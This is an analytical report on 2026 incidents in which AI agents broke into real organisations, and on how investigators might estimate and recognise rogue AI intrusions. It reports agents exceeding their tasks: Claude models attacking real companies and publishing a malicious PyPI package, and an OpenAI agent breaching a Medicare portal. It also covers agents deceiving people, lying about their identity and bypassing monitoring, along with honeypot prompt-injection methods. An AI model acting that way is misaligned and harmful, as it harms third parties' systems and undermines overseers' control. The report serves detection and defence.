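OpenAI's 21 July 2026 disclosure about Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to check its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. Across six of those runs, Claude broke into the systems of three real organisations.

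The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a made-up company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. Irregular, an outside firm, ran the test environments. Claude's prompt described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between the two firms.

In four of the runs, the made-up company had the same name as a real one. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python packages. Fifteen real systems ran it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware, and Mythos 5 used credentials stolen from the scanner to get further into that company's systems. In the sixth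 run, a research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

The earliest of these incidents dates from April. Anthropic found all three by 24 July and tried to contact the organisations on 27 July. It reached two, and neither had noticed anything. Its post also says that the affected organisations had not detected the activity, but it is unclear how Anthropic could know this about the third.

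The two organisations therefore had no first explanation. If they had investigated, they might well have blamed an ordinary thief, because Claude had used basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords, but this is a guess. Knowing that a rogue AI was a possible cause would not have helped them, because they weren't investigating anything.

PyPI's security systems caught the malicious package and removed it automatically. This was the right response, but it did not require anyone to work out who had written the package, and Anthropic doesn't say whether a person at PyPI looked at it.

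Anthropic had the transcripts for up to three months without noticing the break-ins they recorded. It says that it and Irregular could have reviewed the transcripts more thoroughly. A real break-in would presumably not have stood out among thousands of transcripts that were supposed to show a model hacking something.

Anthropic regards these incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, since it had told the models to attack and had misinformed them about where they were. That is fair for most of the runs, but Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising that its target was real. Mythos 5 reasoned early on that publishing the package on the real internet would be wrong, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026. Nobody had authorised or directed an attack on these three organisations, so the break-ins count as rogue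 AI activity whatever the models believed.

The Australian government also missed a break-in. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and texts tabled in the Australian parliament in November, reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme, between about 4 and 5 in the morning on 19 June. (Prime Minister Anthony Albanese gave the date as 18 June, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). It was still 18 June in the United States.)

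Albanese said investigators would examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after reviewing past agent runs, but did not tell the agency responsible, Services Australia, until 10 September, 83 days after the break-in.

OpenAI sent its email to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff found it about a day and a half later. In it, OpenAI reported a "security vulnerability" and explained that one of its models had used the flaw to read parts of internal files and create a small test file on the server. On 14 September the agency's head of information security told other executives about "a potential vulnerability". OpenAI had used much the same words and had plainly stated that a model was involved, so this was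 not another case of a familiar label concealing an AI. The label did leave out the more urgent fact that something had already used the flaw. The prime minister's office heard about the incident nine days after the email arrived. Nobody blamed the wrong party, but the wording may have contributed to that delay.

### Victims who have not said what they thought

Google's Gemini model entered the systems of three companies in May 2026, also during tests run by Irregular. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports that one company had the same name as the fictional target, and that Gemini guessed a password to get in. Gemini entered the other two with credentials it found in public code repositories.

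Google confirmed the break-ins on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal reported them. Irregular had told the affected AI developers about the problem in late July, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Google said it had not needed to announce the incidents because its safety checks had worked as intended.

In Eastern Eye's *How did Google's Gemini end up hacking three real companies?*, Google's head of security engineering, Heather Adkins, says that Google "ensured the three entities were made aware". Her statement doesn't show whether the companies had already noticed the break-ins. Google would have needed to notify them even if they had noticed nothing, or if one had found the break-in in May and blamed a criminal.

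Even less is known about two other incidents that ETV Bharat mentions. Meta disclosed one linked to Irregular's tests and said its model had not escaped from a secure environment or carried out an advanced attack. Anthropic reported a fourth break-in by Claude in September, after one of its researchers resigned over safety concerns. The article doesn't say what the victims noticed in either case.

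Outsiders discovered some of OpenAI's activity on US government websites. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), a report by the AI research group Transluce, describes more than 200,000 requests to an Education Department site on 17 June. One was a crude attempt at SQL injection, which hides a database command in an ordinary web request. The site normally returned figures for one state at a time, selected by a number, and the agents added "OR 1=1" to that number. The attempt failed, but a badly protected database would have treated every row as a match, because one always equals one.

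The agents seem to have been answering a question from DeepSearchQA, Google's public test of web research. The question was which of four southern states had the most school counsellors relative to the number of students reported as victims of race-related bullying. The agents' requests matched its year, subject and states. More than 10,000 of the requests also carried a tag beginning with "oai". The agents were probably OpenAI's, but the company was still investigating the incident in late September and has not confirmed the link.

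The department's staff would have had trouble working this out from their own logs, because the agents sent their requests through Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive that fetches pages when users ask it to. Anyone who traced the traffic would presumably have arrived at the archive, much as the investigators in Lin's example arrived at Karen's computer in Arkansas. Cable and colleagues could see the requests because the archive publishes what it saves.

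They told the department on 25 September, 100 days after the attempt. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites* quotes the department's reply that reviews had found no evidence of any effect on its website or databases. The quoted reply does not show whether anybody noticed the 200,000 requests in June, or what they thought was causing them.

OpenAI did confirm incidents at two other federal bodies. Outlook India's *In America, OpenAI's "Rogue" AI Agents Are Now Showing Up* reports that OpenAI's agents used a developer's credentials, found online, to get public data from the Census Bureau. The agents also collected public information from two sites run by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator. Chicago officials said OpenAI had told them its technology had taken public information from a city website. OpenAI says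 that none of this was a breach. Some of these agencies may have noticed nothing that needed explaining, because an agent reading a public page can look like any other visitor. The Census Bureau might have noticed unusual use of the credentials, but it would have had good reason to suspect the developer who owned them.

Two further groups of incidents are too uncertain to count. Cable and colleagues found 899 requests to Canada's national archives, apparently from agents looking for divorce records from 1905 to 1911. Thirteen contained attack code, but the researchers do not confidently attribute them to OpenAI. The other group involves small websites where OpenAI's agents seem to have left each other messages. Satter and Seetharaman report researchers' counts ranging from at least 10 to 23 sites. The reporters tried to contact the owners of several sites, but none replied. Fortune (2026)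 describes one of the sites, a high-school teacher's chemistry wiki that the agents edited nearly 30 times from May to July.

### Counting the cases

The table below includes RubyGems, DseWiki and Hugging Face as well as the new cases. The delay runs from the start of the activity until somebody connected it with the right AI, as far as the sources allow.

| Case | Date of activity | Did the victim notice? | First label | Who found the true cause | Delay |
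|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (ROME) | Not reported; the paper is from 2025 | Yes | Misconfigured controls or an outside break-in | Alibaba's own researchers | Not reported |
| RubyGems | From 5 May 2026 | Yes | Malicious attack or spam campaign | Outside researchers | About four months |
| DseWiki | From 24 May 2026 | Yes | Spam | Outside researchers, though OpenAI reportedly knew earlier | About three months |
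| Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | Yes | An attacker's AI agents | OpenAI, with Hugging Face's evidence | Nine days |
| Three organisations (Claude) | From April 2026 | Two did not; third unclear | None for two; third not reported | Anthropic | About three months for the earliest |
| Fourth Claude incident | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Three companies (Gemini) | May 2026 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported; Irregular alerted the developers in late July | Not reported |
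| Meta's model | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Medicare portal | 19 June 2026 | No | None before OpenAI's email | OpenAI | At most 54 days, and 83 before it told the victim |
| US Education Department | 17 June 2026 | Not reported | Not reported | Outside researchers | At most 100 days |
| Census Bureau, SEC and Chicago | Mid-2026 | Not reported | Not reported | OpenAI, for at least the two federal bodies | Not reported |

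There are 17 cases, counting each organisation once and assuming that the Meta case and the fourth Claude incident involved one victim each. Alibaba, RubyGems and DseWiki support the claim that people first turn to a familiar explanation. Hugging Face is evidence against it, because its staff publicly identified an AI within days. The other 13 cases aren't evidence either way. Nobody noticed the activity in three of them (the two organisations that Anthropic reached and the Medicare portal). For the remaining ten, nobody has reported what the victim first thought, or whether the victim noticed at all.

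DseWiki is the weakest of the three supporting cases, because the word "spam" comes from Willison and Business Today, not from the moderator himself.

The score also depends on how strictly one reads the claim. Hugging Face recognised an AI but assumed that it was working for a human attacker. If the claim is only that people overlook an AI acting alone, Hugging Face supports it too, and the score becomes four to none. If it is that the familiar explanation stops the victim from ever considering the AI, Alibaba also counts against it, because its researchers worked out the answer without outside help, and the score becomes two to two. Four cases are too few to support a rate under any reading, and all four were unusual enough that somebody wrote about them.

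Asking the organisations for their security tickets from the days in question could fill in several of the ten blanks. A ticket labelled "stolen password" or "bot traffic" would show how staff had explained the activity, and if there is no ticket, they probably never noticed it. Australia's investigators are already looking into why nobody detected the Medicare breach, and they could put the same question to the health institute that the agent tried first. The institute's defences held, so its staff may have seen the failed attempt and labelled it.

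## How common unauthorised AI activity is among incidents

AI agents sometimes cause incidents, as they did at the 17 organisations affected in 2025 and 2026, but an investigator also needs to know how often. She should consider agents routinely if they cause one intrusion in 100, but if they cause one in 100,000 she can usually wait until something odd turns up. A rough estimate requires a count of all incidents and a count of those that agents caused without authorisation, and neither count is good.

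### What the breach and outage figures cover

Verizon's 2026 report is the obvious source for incidents in general. It covers about 22,000 confirmed breaches, which are incidents where data reached somebody unauthorised. About 20,000 of these involved neither staff error nor misuse of legitimate access, so they are roughly what most people mean by intrusions.

Verizon's sample combines its own investigations, incidents that became public, and cases sent by almost a hundred organisations, including forensics firms, police forces and cyber insurers. For this edition, Verizon also collected data in bulk on ransomware gangs and on large extortion and espionage campaigns, so the sample probably over-represents attackers who make themselves known. Ransomware featured in 48% of the breaches. Publicity also affects the figures for state attackers. ASIS International reports that in the previous year's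 edition, espionage-motivated breaches rose by 163% to 17% of the total, which Verizon attributed mainly to public cases. An AI agent acting without authorisation makes no ransom demand and belongs to no known campaign, so its break-ins are less likely to be in the sample.

Blaming criminals for breaches that AI agents committed would distort the figures without anyone noticing. Suppose agents committed 50 of the breaches and investigators blamed criminals for them all. The share for organised crime would be only about 0.3 percentage points too high, but the count for AI would be zero instead of 50. A later correction might not reach the records, because Verizon anonymises its cases and says it could not match private information about a well-known breach to its own data.

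*Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026) draws on surveys by the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres. In the 2025 survey, half of 754 operators had suffered an outage with a real impact in the previous three years. Of the 96 respondents who named the main cause of their latest such outage, 45% chose power. If an AI agent caused an outage by overloading a server, the outage would probably go under IT systems or networks, or under "third-party provider" if the server belonged to a supplier.

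With only 96 answers, a rare cause may not appear at all. If agents caused one outage in 1,000 and every operator recognised them, the chance of at least one such answer would be about 9%. The results also depend on how the question is framed. Uptime does not count human error as a primary cause, so human error has no share in that chart. But in a separate survey, 92% of respondents said human error had contributed at least a little to significant outages. A similar question about AI agents would be easy to add.

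Uptime also collected reports of 122 outages from news, social media and company statements in 2025, but it rates the accuracy of these reports as "poor". It leaves out the smallest outages and, generally, security breaches that did not stop a service completely. The freight company's crashed database would probably be too minor to count. These figures help show how often power or networks fail, but they don't give a rate for AI, so the estimate below covers only intrusions.

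### Which AI cases to count

Counts of AI incidents range from three to tens of thousands, depending on what is included. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) counted three major incidents by 9 September in which agents got out of their sandboxes. Later that month, Common Dreams' *AI Giants Probe 'Tens of Thousands' of Security Incidents* relayed an Axios report, based on unnamed sources, that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes. Some involved hijacked websites, while others involved agents that set up message boards or tried to bypass monitoring, which they could do without leaving the company's own systems.

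METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against their user's intention. METR began the list for its Frontier Risk Report, which covers February and March 2026. Eighteen cases come from METR's own tests, 21 from Anthropic's system cards (safety reports that accompany new models), three from an OpenAI blog post, and two from companies that shared them anonymously. METR scores each case for deception and for how far the agent overstepped its task, but its summary doesn't give the number of agents that reached outside systems. Probably few of the agents in METR's own tests did. METR believes most of the cases from public documents happened during real use, but an agent can disobey its user without accessing anyone else's computers.

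The 44 cases are also a selection. METR judged more than 100 solutions in its tests to be cheating and listed only the most interesting. All the cases came from METR or AI companies, and none from victims. METR acknowledges that companies may have missed or withheld much worse incidents. The list is good evidence that agents do such things, but dividing 44 by a number of intrusions would not give a meaningful rate.

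The Loss of Control Observatory, a project funded by the UK government's AI Security Institute, relies instead on what users post on X. It looks for clear evidence of scheming or related behaviour and has recorded more than 1,600 cases since November 2025, according to Digital Trends' *A new watchdog is tracking when AI goes rogue* (2026). In one case, described in Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026), an Australian gym member's agent removed somebody else from the waiting list for a popular class to get its user the place. The person removed would probably have blamed the booking software. The observatory considers its total an underestimate because it learns of a case only if a user notices it, thinks it important and posts about it.

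A rate among intrusions should count only cases in which an agent got into another organisation's systems without permission. This happened to nine of the 17 organisations: Hugging Face, the Australian Medicare portal, four that Claude entered and three that Gemini entered. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* adds a tenth, a real website that an OpenAI model operated with credentials it had found during a test run by Irregular. It also describes a UK government test in which an agent invented several people to persuade a volunteer to approve malicious code. That was an attack, but it is debatable whether it should count as a break-in.

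A rate meant for investigators should leave out incidents that nobody noticed, because those never reach an investigator. At least three of the ten victims noticed nothing, and only Hugging Face is known to have detected the intrusion on its own. So between one and seven of the confirmed break-ins reached an investigator because the victim detected them.

### All intrusions, or only the strange ones

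The rate depends heavily on the reference class, which is the set of incidents within which the rate is calculated. The table uses two reference classes, all intrusions and those that seem to have had no purpose, and three values for the number of AI break-ins that victims noticed in a year (one, ten and 100). Only the value of one comes from a confirmed case. The other two are assumptions that allow for break-ins that investigators blamed on someone else. The value of 100 would be right if, for example, 20,000 episodes were under review and one in 200 was a break-in that the victim noticed.

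The denominator for all intrusions is Verizon's 20,000 breaches. Roughly 10,700 of these involved ransomware, which leaves about 9,300. The table is based on two assumptions: that investigators found no profit and no evident use for the data in 5% of the remaining breaches, or about 460, and that half of the AI break-ins in the second and third rows would fit the same description. The only case in the first row is Hugging Face, where agents took files of hacking exercises.

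| AI break-ins that victims noticed | Share of all 20,000 intrusions | Share of the 460 with no apparent purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Hugging Face only) | 0.005% | 0.2% |
| 10 (assumed) | 0.05% | 1% |
| 100 (assumed) | 0.5% | 11% |

In every row, the rate is more than twenty times higher among the apparently purposeless intrusions. The 5% is a guess. If the true figure were 1%, the middle estimate in the last column would be about 5%. If it were 20%, the estimate would be about 0.3%. Even the lowest row could be too high, because Verizon counts only some of the world's intrusions, while the AI cases come from worldwide news. The calculation also compares AI break-ins from 2026 with intrusion totals that end in October 2025, because later totals don't exist yet.

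The two columns are consistent because they apply at different stages of an investigation. Before an investigator knows anything about a case, the rate for all intrusions is the right starting point. Once she knows that nobody demanded money and the data seems useless, she can start from the higher rate for the narrower class. That rate already accounts for the absence of a ransom demand, so using that absence as further evidence would count it twice and could move her estimate from 1% to nearly 20% with no new evidence.

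The freight company's lead couldn't use the narrower class, because a thief could sell a customer list. He would have to start from all intrusions, where the estimates range from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 200. In the worked example, an AI became more likely than not at about 1 in 450, which falls within that range, so the estimates don't settle his case.

An investigator could get the rate he wanted by narrowing the class of incidents he compares. Among intrusions in which the intruder used a leaked password, copied a freight database and crashed it on a Sunday, the rate of unauthorised AI activity might be 100%, but there would be only one such case. A useful class has to be specific enough to resemble the incident and still contain enough countable cases to estimate a rate.

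### How a missing cause stays missing

The recorded rate also depends on how often investigators recognise an agent:

recorded rate = true rate × share of cases recognised

If investigators never consider whether an AI caused an incident, the recorded rate of AI incidents is zero, however high the true rate is. Rarely recognising AI involvement has nearly the same effect. Suppose agents cause 10 of the 1,000 incidents in a year, and investigators recognise one agent in 20. There is a 60% chance that the year's records will show no AI incidents. The next investigator to check those records sees an apparently good reason not to consider an AI, so the next agent goes unrecorded too.

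Incident records might contain no AI cases because victims didn't suspect an AI, or because agents hardly ever broke into anything. We can't tell which from the records alone, so they should neither reassure nor alarm anyone. Some cases can be found without the victims suspecting an AI, however, and AI companies or outside researchers brought most of the known ones to light without relying on such suspicions.

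Investigators could estimate how common rogue AI is by re-examining a random sample of old cases. Verizon's contributors could draw 300 of the roughly 3,000 external breaches with no recorded variety of actor and check the evidence again for signs of rogue AI. If they found no agents, they could be about 95% confident that agents were responsible for less than 1% of those breaches, because a higher share would usually have produced at least one case in the sample. If they could recognise only half of the agents, the limit would be 2%. The sample has to be random because the strangest cases may not be representative of the rest. It should also include some breaches that investigators attributed to criminals, because they could have mistaken an agent for a criminal.

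A victim's records may not be enough to identify an agent, so the other approach is to start with developers' logs. Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs found six in which Claude broke into real organisations, or about 1 in 23,500. Unlike the rates in the table, this one has a known numerator and denominator. But an investigator needs a different figure, the share of break-ins that come from an AI agent's run. The models had also been told to hack something, so the rate is little help in estimating how often an agent would break in while looking up freight prices.

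Developers can search only the records they hold. If somebody downloads an open-weight model and runs it on a private server, its developer has no log. Companies also decide how much to look for and disclose. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that OpenAI set the terms of METR's review of the Hugging Face attack and limited it to one week. The same article quotes a US congressman, Suhas Subramanyam, who believed the attack was unprecedented but couldn't be sure, because companies report such incidents voluntarily. According to The Decoder, METR wants systematic, independently led investigations whenever agents cause serious incidents. These would improve the count of serious cases, but somebody would first have to recognise that an agent was involved.

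### Estimating what two searches missed

Two incomplete searches can give a rough estimate of how many incidents both missed. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way.

Suppose a developer searches its logs and finds 20 incidents. A separate team searches public websites for traces of the same developer's agents and finds 15, of which five are also on the developer's list. The outside team therefore found five of the developer's 20, or a quarter. If it was equally good at finding everything else, its 15 incidents are about a quarter of the total, which would be 60:

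estimated total = (first count × second count) / number found by both = (20 × 15) / 5 = 60

Together the searches found 30 different incidents, so about 30 are still missing.

This works only if being on one list does not make an incident more or less likely to be on the other. Suppose the developer had published its list first and the outside team had used it to decide where to look. The team might still find 15 incidents, but 12 of them would be on the developer's list. The formula would then give a total of 25. Together the searches would have found 23, so only two would seem to be missing, even if the true number was still 60. If the team instead deliberately avoided places the developer had already checked, the overlap would be small and the estimate far too high.

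The searches of 2026 heavily influenced each other. The Hugging Face attack prompted the Nightingale Collective, Anthropic and OpenAI to start looking, and Jonas Wiedermann-Möller then worked from the collective's data. Common Dreams quotes OpenAI as expecting its review to take months, so outsiders' findings could influence it too. When researchers told OpenAI about an incident, its staff knew what to look for in the logs, so their confirmation was not an independent discovery.

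Several searches also shared the same blind spots. Outside researchers could find agents that left messages on public pages or put "oai" in their names, but they would find no trace of an agent that quietly logged in with a stolen password. Other searches could not overlap. Anthropic's logs contain Claude's break-ins and Google's contain Gemini's, so the formula would require dividing by zero. The break-ins by Claude, Gemini and the OpenAI model that operated a website also came from tests by one firm, Irregular, and resulted partly from one mistaken set-up, so they are a poor sample of what agents do elsewhere.

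In a better design, a developer and an outside team would agree in advance on the period and the kind of incident, search without seeing each other's results, and give both lists to a third party to compare. The estimate would still omit incidents that neither method could detect, so it would be a minimum, but a more useful minimum than the present count.

### Why past rates go out of date

Verizon (2026) said in its press release that its data predate the latest advances in frontier models, the most capable AI systems available. The data also predate almost every known break-in by an agent. Even a perfect count of agents in Verizon's sample would therefore describe a period when far fewer agents could carry out a break-in.

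Verizon's report classes 45% of employees as regular users of AI on their work devices, up from 15% a year earlier. That figure includes ordinary chatbot use, so it is only a rough guide to the use of agents. Suppose the number of tasks given to agents also tripled every year, while the chance of each task ending in a break-in and the number of human intrusions stayed the same. If agents caused 1 in 2,000 intrusions at the start, they would cause about 1 in 670 after one year and 1 in 220 after two. An investigator who was right to ignore agents when she learned the job could be wrong to do so two years later, even if she had seen no sign of the change in her own cases.

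The observatory's figures seem to show faster growth, with more than 300 cases in July 2026, nearly twice as many as in June. Publicity may explain some of that increase, because people who read about the Hugging Face attack that month may have been more likely to recognise odd behaviour in their own agents and post about it.

The rate per task could also fall. METR thinks routine monitoring could have caught all 44 of its incidents if anyone had applied it. At least eight of the ten known break-ins happened during companies' tests, which the companies can isolate better or stop. The agents that customers use at work are harder to contain because many need internet access to be useful. Better testing could therefore prevent most break-ins of the kind known so far, while a different kind could become more common.

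Verizon's next report should cover November 2025 to October 2026, which includes nearly all of these cases. If its list of actors stays the same, the report may still not attribute any of them to an AI.

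## Evidence that would point to an AI acting alone

If the base rate of rogue AI activity is between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 200 intrusions, an investigator needs evidence from the case itself before she can seriously consider a rogue AI as the explanation. She has to work out whether an AI was choosing the actions and, if so, whether a person was directing it. Most technical clues help only with the first question, because a criminal's agent and a rogue agent can run on the same model and leave the same traces.

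This limits how much she can learn from technical clues. Suppose a human-directed AI attack has a prior of 0.01 and rogue AI activity a prior of 0.001, as in the freight company's worked example. She then finds technical evidence that rules out every explanation without an AI. The probability of rogue AI activity is now 0.001 / 0.011, or about 9%. More signs of machine speed would not change this, since they are equally likely under both remaining explanations.

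The table gives a rough likelihood ratio for each type of clue. The first column of numbers compares a rogue AI with a person using ordinary hacking tools but no AI, and the second compares it with a human-directed AI attack. Only the figures for machine-written code are based on measurements. The others are guesses and could reasonably be several times higher or lower.

| Clue | Against a human without AI | Against a human-directed AI attack | How easily someone could fake it |
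|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-written code | 10 at best | About 1 | Very easily, by using AI |
| Speed and working hours | 2 | About 1 | Very easily, with a script |
| Many parallel attempts that adapt | 10 | About 1 | Easily, with AI agents |
| Effort out of proportion to the gain | 5 | 5 | Fairly easily, but with little reason to |
| Comments addressed to a task | 50 | 3 | Easily |
| Self-identification | 10 | 2 | Very easily |
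| Close match with a confirmed rogue AI incident | 100 | 100 | With difficulty, until the details are public |
| Developer's or operator's logs | Over 1,000 | Over 1,000 | With difficulty, except by whoever holds them |

### Code, speed and parallel attempts

Programs that detect machine-written code do badly on unfamiliar material. *AICD Bench* (Orel, Azizov and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on code from 77 language models in nine programming languages. It used the macro-F1 score, which weights performance on human and machine code equally and has a maximum of 1. When both the programming language and the purpose of the code matched the detectors' training examples, the average score was 0.63. When the purpose was new, it fell to about 0.20. Over the whole test, every detector trained for the study scored worse than random guessing. An improvised attack script would probably be unfamiliar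 to most detectors.

The detectors also mistook human code for machine code more often than the reverse. They all misclassified some of the same human code, but no piece of machine code was misclassified by every detector. Some human programmers would therefore be suspected of being an AI whichever detector the investigator chose.

A second test by Orel and colleagues included hybrid code, which a person wrote and a model then completed or rewrote. The best detector labelled 78.1% of the machine-written code, 7.4% of the human code and 58.1% of the hybrid code as "AI". Machine-written code was therefore about 10.6 times as likely as human code to get the label, but only 1.3 times as likely as hybrid code. Criminals who use AI produce both machine-written and hybrid code, so the label hardly helps to distinguish them from a rogue agent.

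Investigators often recover only fragments of code, which are harder to classify as human or AI-written than whole files. *From Tokens to Files* (2026) reports tests of a detector on human code from before AI assistants were common. The detector wrongly flagged 9% to 10% of code blocks and 17% of single lines as AI-written, roughly ten times its error rate for whole files.

Speed is also weak evidence that an AI acted alone. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic attributed to a Chinese state group, people gave tasks to copies of Claude Code. According to Blaze Media's *'Unprecedented': AI company documents startling discovery after thwarting 'sophisticated' cyberattack*, Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, at "physically impossible request rates". That was much too fast for a human at a keyboard, but humans were still in charge. Activity at four in the morning is weak evidence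 too, because a criminal can leave an agent running overnight.

Pauses may be slightly more useful. The people running that campaign had to check Claude's results because it sometimes claimed to have found things it hadn't. An investigator could look for delays at points where a person would have had to make a decision. Such delays would suggest that a person was involved, but their absence would mean little, since some criminals will not supervise their agents.

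Large numbers of failed attempts are better evidence of an AI. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the roughly 17,600 actions in the Hugging Face attack failed, but together they opened a route for the agents. A human team would find it tedious to try so many different approaches, and an ordinary script wouldn't keep inventing new ones. But OpenAI expects criminals to start attacking organisations with groups of agents soon. If it is right, this clue will remain good evidence that an AI was involved but will still reveal almost nothing about who directed it.

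### Decoys that identify AI agents

Defenders can also set up a honeypot, a decoy computer left open to attract intruders. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024) describes one that Palisade Research ran on ten internet addresses. It contained hidden instructions for language models, such as a request to send back a particular command. Ordinary attack software would ignore the request, but a curious human might follow it, so Reworr and Volkov also measured response times. Their own test agents typically answered within 1.7 seconds, while people needed several seconds to read and type.

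In about three months the decoys recorded 8,130,731 attempts and eight potential AI agents, about one per million attempts. One of the eight often took more than ten seconds between commands, and Reworr and Volkov thought it was more likely a person. Response time could not identify AI agents without the hidden instructions, because most ordinary attack software also responded within 1.7 seconds. The count is now out of date, and it covers attempts on decoys, so it can't serve as a base rate for successful intrusions.

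Newer models can recognise this trick. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) planted a well-known hidden instruction on a decoy server and had agents running five recent models attack it 30 times. All the agents noticed the trick, and none gave its real model name. In 12 of the 21 runs that the researchers could fairly judge, the agent concluded that the server was a trap.

Pasquini and colleagues had more success when agents had to identify their model to get something. One of their decoys offers login keys for electricity substations to agents that state which model they run on and then write several short maintenance records. Agents gave their real model in 14 of 15 runs when the decoy asked this way. In a larger test with 15 models, the researchers combined the stated names with writing style and identified the right model in 90% to 92% of runs on two decoys. Using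 style alone, they identified it in about half.

When agents running six of the models were told to give a false name, they did so in 92% of runs. Identification by stated name fell from 95% to 8%, while identification by writing style fell only from 81% to 77%. This suggests that it is easy to make an agent lie about its name but harder to disguise its writing style.

These are good results for identifying a model, but an AI agent carried out every attack in the study, on the researchers' instructions. The study therefore doesn't show how often the method would mistake a human intruder for an AI, or whether it could tell a rogue agent from an obedient one. The researchers found that the recognisable style came from the model more than from its task, so the style is unlikely to reveal what the task was or who set it. A criminal who wanted to implicate OpenAI could use an OpenAI model to produce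 the same style.

The freight company could not have used this method after the intrusion, because the agent copied its database without having to write a maintenance record.

### Signs that nobody gave the order

Effort out of proportion to the gain can suggest an AI acting alone, because people who direct an attack usually want something from it. Slashdot's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Tried to Breach Government Site in May* (2026) describes an agent that tried to break into a government website during a simple data-retrieval task. Few people would risk prosecution to complete such a task, but an agent that has learned to finish its task by any available means may not consider the risk.

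The clue is still only moderately strong, because an investigator may not know what the data is worth to somebody else, and criminals' agents can also waste effort on worthless files. As agents become cheaper to run, criminals will have less reason to prevent this waste.

An AI working on a task may leave comments that make sense only to another agent, a user or whoever is marking a test. For example, the first request for help on the OpenAI agents' message board began "Agent seeks", named a file and ended "upload if found!" A victim who found a note like this would have strong evidence that an AI was involved, and some evidence that it was doing something other than stealing.

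An agent's description of its task may be wrong because somebody lied to it. The people behind the espionage campaign told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were using it for defensive testing. If Claude had left a comment on a victim's server about an authorised test, the comment would have matched its instructions, and an investigator could easily have mistaken the espionage for a test that had gone wrong.

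Self-identification is weaker evidence, even when nobody is trying to deceive the investigator. In 32% of runs in the larger decoy test, agents gave at least one false name without being told to lie. Most of these names belonged to retired models or were obvious placeholders, and 13 of the 15 models claimed at some point to be the same old version of Claude. An intruder that gives a retired model's name may well be an AI, but the name is poor evidence of which company made it. The "oai" names in the RubyGems packages were more informative because there were hundreds of them and they fitted other evidence.

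A link to another incident can be the best evidence available to a victim without access to logs. Its value depends on how unusual the shared details are and whether an impostor could have copied them. After the Nightingale Collective published the wiki agents' messages in September 2026, anyone could reuse their odd phrases and file names. Matches from before that date, or with unpublished details, therefore deserve more weight. A conclusion based only on the link also can't be more certain than the explanation of the other incident.

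Using the table's figures, an investigator who has already established that an AI was involved starts with a 9% probability of rogue AI activity. Disproportionate effort raises this to 33%, and a comment addressed to a task then raises it to 60%. The 60% figure assumes that the two clues are independent, which they may not be, since the same odd task could produce both. A close match with a confirmed rogue AI incident would by itself raise the probability from 9% to 91%. Without such a match or the logs, she could reasonably suspect a rogue AI but would have trouble establishing it.

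### Why the logs decide

An agent's logs can show both whether it broke into a system and whether anyone told it to, because they may contain its instructions as well as its actions. At the research firm, the logs would contain a request for freight prices, followed by a login with the contractor's password. If the time and address of the login matched the freight company's records, that would show that the agent had broken in, and the request would show that nobody had asked it to. If the logs instead contained an order to copy the customer database, the same login would show that a person had directed the attack.

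Logs have also helped to explain human-directed attacks. Pasquini and colleagues describe a campaign in which the security firm Unit 42 identified the attacker's model and software from session logs that the attacker had accidentally exposed. Few victims will get logs this way, so they usually depend on the developer or operator to provide them. Redwood Research, one of the outside reviewers of the Hugging Face attack, took no payment from OpenAI but still needed its records.

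The logs have to cover everything the agent read, since someone could have planted an instruction on a web page. They may also be incomplete or contain faked entries like those from the Hugging Face attack, so the safest evidence is a match between records that two parties kept separately. A victim who asks a company to search its logs could hold back one or two details, such as the exact name of a copied file, and see whether the company can supply them.

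Complete logs would not settle every argument about whether a person directed the AI. A ZDNET article carried by SoylentNews described the Hugging Face attack as the work of an agent "under the direction of OpenAI's AI safety researchers", because they had set it to attempt break-ins as part of a test. A reader who uses "direction" that broadly could accept the logs and still say people directed the attack.

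### When it is worth asking

An investigator needs much less evidence to ask about an AI than to conclude that one was responsible. Let p be the probability that a rogue AI caused the incident, C the cost of asking the likely developer or operator, d the chance that asking reveals the truth if it did, and B the loss that the victim would then avoid. Asking is worthwhile on average if p × d × B is greater than C, so the threshold is:

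p = C / (d × B)

As an invented example, suppose asking costs $500 and has a 0.5 chance of revealing the truth, which would avoid a loss of $1 million. The threshold is then $500 / (0.5 × $1,000,000), or 1 in 1,000.

At the middle estimate of the base rate, 1 in 2,000 intrusions, the investigator needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of only about 2 to reach the threshold. To be 95% sure that a rogue AI was responsible, she would need a combined ratio of about 38,000. One odd clue may therefore be enough to justify an email, but it would be a very weak basis for a public accusation.

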